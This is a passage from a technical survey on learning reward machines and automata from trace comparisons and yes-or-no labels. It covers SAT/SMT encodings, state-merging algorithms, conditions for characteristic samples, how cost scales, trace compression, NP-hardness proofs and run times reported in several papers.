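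### Adding yes-or-no labels

Under the membership-respecting definition, a strict answer does not prove that two traces end in different states, so Shah and colleagues also ask the teacher to label some traces as acceptable or unacceptable.

They extend the SAT encoding of Heule and Verwer. In the notation used here, x(u,q) still means that trace u ends in state q, and a new variable z(q) means that state q accepts. If a person says that v is better than w, the formula contains this clause for all states p and q:

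not x(w,p) or not x(v,q) or not z(p) or z(q).

If w ends in p, v ends in q and p accepts, then q must accept. This clause is always true when both traces end in the same state. A label is simpler to encode. If x(v,q) is true, z(q) must be true when v is labelled acceptable and false when v is labelled unacceptable.

Shah and colleagues describe the problem as merging nodes in a prefix tree. For a given number of states, their program uses a SAT solver to choose all the merges together rather than one pair at a time, and it searches for the smallest number of states that works.

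To choose a question, the program finds two automata that fit the answers so far and collects traces on which they disagree. For example, one automaton might accept every trace with a delivery, and the other every trace that ends at the desk. The first accepts cdc and rejects d, while the second does the opposite. If the person prefers cdc to d, the program rules out the second automaton. The program could also ask the person to label either trace. It chooses between the two kinds of question by weighing the effort each takes against how much it should narrow the candidates, based partly on how useful each kind has been so far.

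In the main experiment, a robot had to learn that after visiting a water tile it must visit a dryer before recharging. The simulated teacher's preferences were random, except that they were consistent with which traces were acceptable. Each time Shah and colleagues doubled the cost of a label, the program used about two more comparisons for every label it avoided. L* needed 11 labels for this task, and the new method could use fewer once a label cost four times as much as a comparison.

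They also tested the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small automata. The next table gives average results for four of them when a label costs eight times as much as a comparison. The costs are calculated from the reported numbers of questions and exclude equivalence queries, which were the same for both methods.

| Language | Labels (labels only) | Labels (both kinds) | Comparisons (both kinds) | Cost (labels only) | Cost (both kinds) |
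|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

Comparisons reduced the number of labels for all seven languages, but they raised the total cost for languages 4 and 7. Their value also depends on the teacher. Shah and colleagues designed the preferences in these tests to be informative. For instance, the teacher preferred whichever of two unacceptable traces took longer to fail beyond recovery.

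The method can also handle some wrong answers. If the answers contradict one another, the SAT solver identifies a group of constraints that cannot all hold, and the program drops the answers that produced them. This may discard correct answers along with the wrong one. The program needed more questions as the error rate rose.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Rahmani and Fu start from a fixed list and use no solver. They sort the traces into ordered blocks and build a tree with one state per prefix. Each compared trace takes its block as its rank, and the other prefixes have no rank yet. If the answers imply no order between two blocks, the algorithm treats those blocks as incomparable.

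The algorithm then goes through the prefixes from shortest to longest, in alphabetical order within each length, and tries to merge each one with the states before it. When two states merge, the states they lead to on the same label must also merge to keep the automaton deterministic. If this would merge states with different ranks, the algorithm undoes the whole merge and tries the next state.

In the running example, dc, cd and cdcd each have a different rank. The algorithm makes these attempts:

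| State | Merge with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| c | ε | accepted; d then joins cd, and dc joins cdc |
| d, cd | ε, c | rejected, because dc would join cd |
| dc, cdc | ε, c | rejected, because cdcd would join cd |
| dc, cdc | d, cd | rejected, because dc and cd have different ranks |
| cdcd | ε, c | accepted |

The result has three states, which is the minimum, but it gives the empty trace the highest rank. It also leaves two transitions undefined because no compared trace uses them.

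### When a sample is rich enough

Rahmani and Fu call a sample "characteristic" if it meets four conditions. Their definition represents each state of the smallest correct automaton by the shortest trace that reaches it, with ties broken alphabetically.

1. Every one-label extension of these shortest traces, and the empty trace, must appear as a prefix in the sample, so that the sample covers every transition.
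2. If a shortest trace and one of the prefixes from condition 1 lead to different states, some common ending must give them different ranks, and the answers must state or imply this.
3. At least one compared trace must end in each state, so that every state has a rank.
4. Whenever two compared traces are equal or one is better, the answers must state or imply it.

Given a characteristic sample, the algorithm returns the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time. It rejects any merge of two different states because the merge would eventually require two different ranks to be equal. If the answers are correct, merging two prefixes that lead to the same state never causes this conflict.

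They tested the algorithm on the bee robot's garden. To generate random traces, they repeatedly either added a tulip, a daisy or an orchid or stopped, each with probability ¼. They compared each trace with a third of the others in one experiment and with half in another. The table gives the number of samples out of ten that were characteristic and the number from which the algorithm learned the correct automaton.

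| Traces | Characteristic (a third) | Correct (a third) | Characteristic (half) | Correct (half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The algorithm succeeded on all 84 characteristic samples but on only 12 of the other 76. With 700 traces, it took an average of 29 seconds in the first experiment and 40 in the second.

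The main obstacle was missing comparisons. In the first experiment, every non-characteristic sample of 300 or more traces failed only the fourth condition. If no chain of "equal" answers connects a trace to the others of its rank, the algorithm gives it a separate rank, which is enough to make the result wrong.

Meeting the fourth condition with random comparisons takes many answers. Comparing each of 200 traces with half of the others takes at least 10,000 answers, or more than eight hours at three seconds each. Because the garden has only four ranks, one could instead compare each new trace with one representative of every rank found so far and stop at the first tie. This would take at most 800 answers, and the remaining comparisons would follow by transitivity.

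### When the sample is not rich enough

An exact solver still guarantees the smallest automaton that fits the answers, while state merging guarantees only a fit. Suppose the running example also includes the answers that cdcd is better than ε, c and d. None of the six compared traces ties with another, so merging gives each its own rank and returns an automaton with six states. An exact solver can give the same rank to traces that were not compared with each other, and it finds an automaton with four states.

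Additional "equal" answers close this gap. If the person says that ε, c, d and dc are equal, merging also returns four states. If they add that cd, cdc and cdd are equal, both methods return five. The merged automaton then ranks all these traces by the number of deliveries, up to two, but has no transition for a second coffee in a row or for anything after the second delivery. An exact solver would choose these missing transitions arbitrarily. It might also return a different five-state machine, such as one that treats a first visit to the desk like picking up a coffee.

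Listing all the smallest machines would reveal such alternatives. For traces with yes-or-no labels, PyPI's *dfa-identify* library does this with a SAT solver.

Merging can still reduce the solver's work. The merged automaton gives an upper limit on the number of states, and a set of prefixes that all conflict with one another gives a lower limit. In the five-state example, ε, c, cd, cdc and cdcd form such a set, so the two limits are equal and the merged automaton is provably as small as possible. If the limits differ, the solver needs to check only the sizes between them. Heule and Verwer found that a more thorough search based on merging was faster than SAT on average, but that SAT with extra clauses did best on the hardest problems.

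## How cost grows with traces, comparisons and states

State merging and constraint solving both start from the distinct prefixes of the compared traces, so the number of prefixes largely determines the size of the problem. Let P be the number of distinct non-empty prefixes, k the number of states, A the number of labels and C the number of comparisons. The next table gives the count for each part of the SMT encoding for totals. Its last column shows the counts for 100 comparisons of 50-step traces, with four labels, five states and no trace in more than one comparison.

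| Part of the encoding | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transition variables d(p,a,q) | Ak² | 100 |
| Placement variables x(u,q) | Pk | 50,000 |
| Rewards r(p,a) | Ak | 20 |
| Returns V(u) | P | 10,000 |
| Propagation clauses | Pk² | 250,000 |
| Guarded reward updates | Pk | 50,000 |
| Comparisons | C | 100 |

The 200 traces have at most 9,484 distinct non-empty prefixes. This is below 200 × 50 = 10,000 because four labels allow only 84 different sequences of one to three labels, so some traces must share their first few labels. Requiring exactly one successor for each pair of state and label adds another 220 clauses.

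The formula grows in proportion to the total length of the traces and to the square of the number of states. With ten states instead of five, the example would have a million propagation clauses and 100,000 updates.

But formula length is a poor guide to solving time. With four labels, five states allow 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) sets of transitions, and ten states allow 10⁴⁰. Going from five states to ten makes the propagation rule four times as long but multiplies the number of candidates by about 10²⁶. More traces do not add candidates. Once the solver has fixed the transitions, propagation determines the state each prefix reaches, and only a linear program remains, with 20 unknown rewards in the five-state case. Extra comparisons can speed up the search if they rule out bad transitions early, although they also give the solver more clauses to process at each step.

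The ranked-outcome reading needs the same propagation clauses but no running totals, so 200 × 5 = 1,000 conditions on the ranks of complete traces replace the 50,000 updates. A pure SAT encoding of totals is larger. With rewards of 0 and 1, returns of up to 50 need six bits, and the binary adders alone can require 840,000 clauses.

### Shared prefixes and implied answers

If all 200 traces begin with the same 40 steps, they have at most 40 + 200 × 10 = 2,040 prefixes, and the number of propagation clauses falls from 250,000 to 51,000. Reusing traces also reduces the number of prefixes. If each new trace is compared with the previous one, 100 comparisons involve 101 traces instead of 200, and so about half as many prefixes.

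Only n − 1 comparisons are needed to determine the complete order of n traces. If the order from best to worst is v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, comparing neighbouring traces gives V(v₁) > V(v₂) > … > V(vₙ), and every other comparison follows by transitivity. For 200 traces, 199 inequalities replace 19,900. No shorter list is enough, because the order of two neighbours can't be derived from the other comparisons. If two neighbours tie, an equality replaces the inequality between them.

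The person usually has to answer more than n − 1 questions, because nobody knows in advance which traces are neighbours. Sorting 200 traces without ties takes at least 1,246 questions in the worst case. The program can then discard all but the 199 answers about neighbours before calling the solver.

Rahmani and Fu instead add the implied answers to the list for their merging algorithm. Each pair of traces has at most one implied answer, and a standard graph algorithm finds them all in time proportional to the cube of the number of traces. Adding them makes sense for ranked outcomes because each implied "better" answer identifies two traces that must end in different states. For totals, the implied answers don't rule out any machine that the original answers allow.

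### Why long totals are harder for a solver

Suppose v and w are 50-step traces with different first labels. Their comparison concerns V(v) and V(w), each computed from the rewards by a chain of 50 updates. At least one update is inactive until the solver has placed all 98 shorter non-empty prefixes. Unless other answers restrict the return after an inactive update, it can take any value, so the comparison rules nothing out. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 helps only a little, because ten unplaced steps can still change the difference between the returns by up to 10.

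With recorded rewards, the solver would find mistakes much sooner, because the rewards can show that two prefixes need different states before it has assigned states to the rest of either trace.

Long traces also weaken the clauses that the solver derives from a contradiction. A 50-step trace can use all 20 transitions of a five-state machine with four labels. If a contradiction depends on all of them, the clause excludes only one of the 95 trillion possible sets of transitions.

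Comparing two separate 50-step traces can therefore add as many as 2,500 propagation clauses and 500 updates, and it provides at most 1.6 bits of information. Comparing two five-step traces adds a tenth as many clauses and updates. Where the task needs long traces, it helps to compare traces that diverge late, because the return from their shared beginning cancels out of the inequality. These conclusions follow from the encoding, and no published experiment appears to have measured the effect for comparisons.

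### Dropping repeated labels

A robot crossing a room may record the same label at many consecutive steps. Trace compression keeps one label from each run of repeats, so aaabbc becomes abc. If the average run is five labels long, the 50-step traces in the example shrink to ten labels, and the number of propagation clauses falls from 250,000 to 50,000.

In a non-stuttering machine, only the first label in a run of identical labels can change the state, so compressing each run to one label never changes a trace's final state. For example, the traces aaabbc and abc end in the same state and have the same rank.

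Shehab and colleagues used compression on their patrol task, which made the whole procedure faster by orders of magnitude. Most of the time saved came from loading fewer pairs into the solver, not from faster solving.

Compression can change a trace's total reward, however, because a machine can stay in the same state and still emit a reward at every step. Suppose a one-state machine gives a reward of −1 for each step in a corridor (b), 3 for coffee (c) and 1 for reaching the desk (d). The trace bbbbc has a return of −4 + 3 = −1, and bd has a return of −1 + 1 = 0, so bd is better. Compression turns them into bc and bd, and the comparison then requires r(b) + r(d) > r(b) + r(c), or r(d) > r(c), which excludes the true rewards because r(d) = 1 and r(c) = 3.

 

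There are two ways to compress traces without this error:

- Require every repeat to give a reward of 0. The delivery machine satisfies this condition, which would also settle its undetermined reward for picking up a second coffee. But the condition rules out any cost per step, such as the corridor charge.
- Record the length of each run. If a non-stuttering machine reads m copies of label a, starting in state p and moving to q, their total reward is r(p,a) + (m − 1) × r(q,a). Since m is known, this is still linear. Each run needs one placement and two updates, whatever its length, and the totals stay exact.

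With ten runs per trace, the second method reduces the example's 50,000 updates to 20,000.

### Hardness for ranked outcomes and totals

Compression and shared prefixes shorten the formula, but probably no method is fast on every list of comparisons. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, in time at most some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Unless P = NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method.

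Rahmani and Fu prove that, for ranked outcomes, it is NP-complete to decide whether some machine with at most k states is consistent with a given list. The problem is in NP because we can run every trace through a proposed machine and check the final ranks in time proportional to the total length of the traces.

To prove that it is NP-hard, they start from a problem long known to be NP-hard: given some sequences to accept and some to reject, is there an automaton with at most k states that does so? They turn it into comparisons by calling all accepted sequences equal, all rejected sequences equal, and every accepted sequence better than every rejected one. The two problems then have the same answer:

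- If an automaton with k states accepts and rejects the right sequences, giving its accepting states a higher rank than the others satisfies every comparison.
- If a ranked machine with k states satisfies every comparison, all accepted sequences end in states of one rank and all rejected sequences in states of a lower rank. Making the states of the first rank accepting gives a suitable automaton.

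The proof uses only two ranks, so the problem is hard even without incomparable outcomes or a long ladder of ranks.

A similar proof for totals follows from the definitions. It adds a new label, $, to mark the end of a trace. The list ranks w$ above w for every sequence w that the automaton must accept, and ranks the two as equal for every w that it must reject. If w ends in state q, the returns of w$ and w differ by r(q,$), so each comparison depends on a single reward.

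Any k-state automaton that accepts and rejects the right sequences can be turned into a reward machine that satisfies every comparison. The reward machine has the same states and transitions, plus a $ transition from every state back to itself. It gives a reward of 1 for $ in accepting states and 0 for everything else. Conversely, in any reward machine that satisfies every comparison, r(q,$) is positive in each state q where a sequence that should be accepted ends, and 0 where one that should be rejected ends. Removing $ and making the states with positive r(q,$) accepting gives a suitable automaton with the same number of states.

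For example, an automaton that accepts cd and rejects dc corresponds to the answers "cd$ is better than cd" and "dc$ is equal to dc". A one-state machine would need the reward for $ to be both positive and 0, so both versions require two states.

Finding the smallest consistent machine for totals is therefore NP-hard. The decision version is also in NP, because given the transitions, a linear program can in polynomial time find suitable rewards or show that none exist. The hardness proof also works with discounting, which multiplies r(q,$) by a positive number and so preserves its sign. The proof needs adjusting for state rewards, because $ would have to lead to states with the right rewards, which might require extra states.

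### When one state is already hard

A linear program solves the problem in polynomial time if the automaton has one state or its transitions are known. Choosing the transitions makes the general problem difficult.

Restricting the rewards to 0 and 1 makes even the one-state problem NP-hard. Michaliszyn and Otop have a proof for a related problem, in which the data show the interval that each total falls in, and their construction can be adapted to comparisons. It starts from 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three alternatives each. For each variable i, there is a label tᵢ for "true" and a label fᵢ for "false", and one further label, s, serves as a unit. The list of comparisons says that:

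- s is better than the empty trace;
- tᵢfᵢ is equal to s, for every variable i;
- the trace made of a clause's three labels is better than the empty trace, for every clause.

For the clause "variable 1 is true, or variable 2 is false, or variable 3 is true", the last trace is t₁f₂t₃.

If every reward is 0 or 1, the first answer makes the reward for s equal to 1. The second then gives exactly one of tᵢ and fᵢ a reward of 1, which sets variable i to true or false. The third requires at least one label in each clause to have a reward of 1, so every clause is true. A consistent one-state machine therefore exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together. "Equal" answers are not essential, because "tᵢfᵢ is better than the empty trace" and "ss is better than tᵢfᵢ" together have the same effect as the second answer.

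Michaliszyn and Otop's own result allows whole-number rewards of any size, but it depends on the fixed intervals [0, 1] and [2, ∞). In their data, the total for s is in the first interval and the total for ss is in the second, so s must be worth exactly 1. Comparisons cannot fix a unit in this way. If the rewards have no upper limit, s can be worth 2 and every tᵢ and fᵢ can be worth 1, which satisfies all the comparisons even when the clauses contradict one another. Any fractional rewards that satisfy a list of comparisons can be rescaled to whole numbers, so the one-state problem with unlimited whole-number rewards is still as easy as a linear program.

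The limit on rewards makes the problem hard even when it is larger than 1. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to R, the list can include labels s₁ to s_R, with s₁ better than the empty trace and each later label better than the one before. These comparisons force the labels' rewards to be 1, 2, …, R in that order, so s₁ is worth exactly 1 and can replace s in the proof. Restricting rewards to a small set to keep the arithmetic simple may therefore make the search for rewards harder.

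### Checking and shrinking a finished machine

Michaliszyn and Otop also study how hard it is to check a machine against a known target, where the two match if they give totals above 0 on exactly the same traces. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given number T. The listed numbers and T are all even. The first machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, adds the i-th number if the i-th label is 1, and finally subtracts T. The second does the same but subtracts T − 1. Every complete string therefore has an even total in the first machine and a total one higher in the second. The machines fail to match only if some string has totals of 0 and 1, which means the numbers added for that string sum to T.

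If the numbers and T are positive, a small change extends this proof to the order of totals. Both machines subtract a very large number at the first step and add it back at the final one. Every incomplete non-empty string then has a far lower total than the empty trace or any complete string. The machines can rank two traces differently only if one is empty and the other is a complete string, and this happens exactly when some of the numbers add up to T.

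Checking only the order of totals can therefore be hard for a teacher, even when both machines are written out in full. Checking exact totals or final ranks is much easier because the teacher can run the machines side by side. The hard cases need very large rewards. Michaliszyn and Otop prove that their version of the problem takes polynomial time if the input's length grows with the size of the rewards rather than their number of digits.

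They also show that shrinking a known machine can be hard, even with small rewards, if each trace's total only has to stay on the same side of 0. They turn a graph into a machine with one state for each vertex and choose the rewards so that the states for connected vertices can never merge. Merging states can then reduce the machine to k + 2 states exactly when k colours are enough to give connected vertices different colours, and deciding whether they are enough is NP-complete. The proof requires the smaller machine to come from merging states and to have rewards no larger than the original's.

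### Measured run times

All the run times in this part are for methods that learn from observed rewards or policies, not comparisons. The only published timings for comparisons of totals appear to be from Quintic, whose solver took up to about 25 minutes per target.

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compared three methods in grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its situation. The agent had to complete three, four or five stages in order before a final action gave a reward. Their own method merges the states of a prefix tree and uses no solver. The other two were an integer-programming method by Hyde and Santos and a method by Abate and colleagues that fits a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of unobserved states.

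| Grid | Traces | Mean length | State merging | Integer program | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 275 | 26.7 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4×4 | 500 | 124.4 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5×5 | 6,000 | 257.6 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

From the 3×3 grid to the 4×4 grid, the total number of recorded steps grew by a factor of 8.5, and the integer program's solving time grew by a factor of about 1,000. It is unclear how much of this slowdown came from longer traces, because the task also gained a stage. With the 5×5 traces and a five-state machine, the encoding for comparisons would need up to 38.6 million propagation clauses before any compression.

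State merging is fast partly because recorded rewards provide a local test. Two states can merge unless they, or the states that must merge with them, have different recorded rewards for the same observation and action. If the data distinguish every pair of states and cover every transition, the time grows linearly with the number of states in the prefix tree. Otherwise it can grow with the cube of that number. Final ranks allow a similar test, as in Rahmani and Fu's algorithm. Because totals provide no such test, a merging program would have to solve a linear program after each attempted merge to check that suitable rewards still exist.

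In a second experiment, on a 25×25 grid with traces of about 225 steps, Wu and colleagues' method took 412 seconds for 1,000 traces and 4,175 seconds for 10,000. They first deleted labels known never to change the machine's state, such as "no event". Without this step, the larger run took more than 18 hours, and the smaller run had not finished after 48 hours. Deleting the labels lost no rewards, because the data recorded rewards against observations and actions, not labels.

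More data sometimes made the search faster. Wu and colleagues normally give the learner extra information from a second machine, which predicts what the agent will see next. Without this information, the learner took about seven and a half hours to produce a reward machine with 218 states from 1,000 traces. With 10,000 traces, it took 71 minutes and produced one with 15 states. The smaller data set probably had too little evidence to show which merges were wrong, so early mistakes forced the program to add states later.

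The experiments by Shehab and colleagues give a better idea of the effect of trace length, although they do not isolate the effect of the number of states. One variation of the patrol task added a hallway between the rooms but kept the same four-state machine. Reaching the later states then took longer label sequences, such as AHBHC instead of ABC, so Shehab and colleagues increased the maximum length from six labels to nine. The number of pairs rose from 7,264 to 241,435, but Z3's solving time rose only from 0.8 to 2.9 seconds. The original task without compression had fewer pairs (168,341) but took 7 seconds, so the number of pairs alone does not determine the solving time.

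Without labels, the growth was much steeper. The patrol task of Shehab and colleagues had 6,895 possible histories of up to six steps and about 382,000 of up to nine, so the number grew almost fourfold with each added step. In their other task, where a warehouse robot picks up and drops off goods, they describe exhaustive solving beyond ten steps as practically infeasible. Their active method reached 13 steps in the patrol task by keeping only about 10,300 histories.

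Both papers prove that histories of length |S|u² are always enough, where |S| is the number of grid squares and u is the maximum number of machine states. For 16 squares and four states, this is 256 steps, far more than the experiments needed. The proof runs the true machine and a candidate machine on the same history. Any longer history must visit the same grid square with the same pair of machine states twice, and removing the steps between the two visits doesn't change the final square or states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* extends the results to data from demonstrations.

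The same cutting argument works for ranked outcomes but not for totals, because the steps it removes may have rewards. For totals, the trace length needed to distinguish two machines depends on the size of the rewards as well as the number of states. Suppose one single-state machine gives 1,000 for c and 1 for d, and another gives 1,001 for c and 1 for d. Both produce the same result for every comparison between traces shorter than 1,000 steps. Comparing c with a trace of 1,000 d's distinguishes them, because the two totals are equal under the first machine and c has the higher total under the second.
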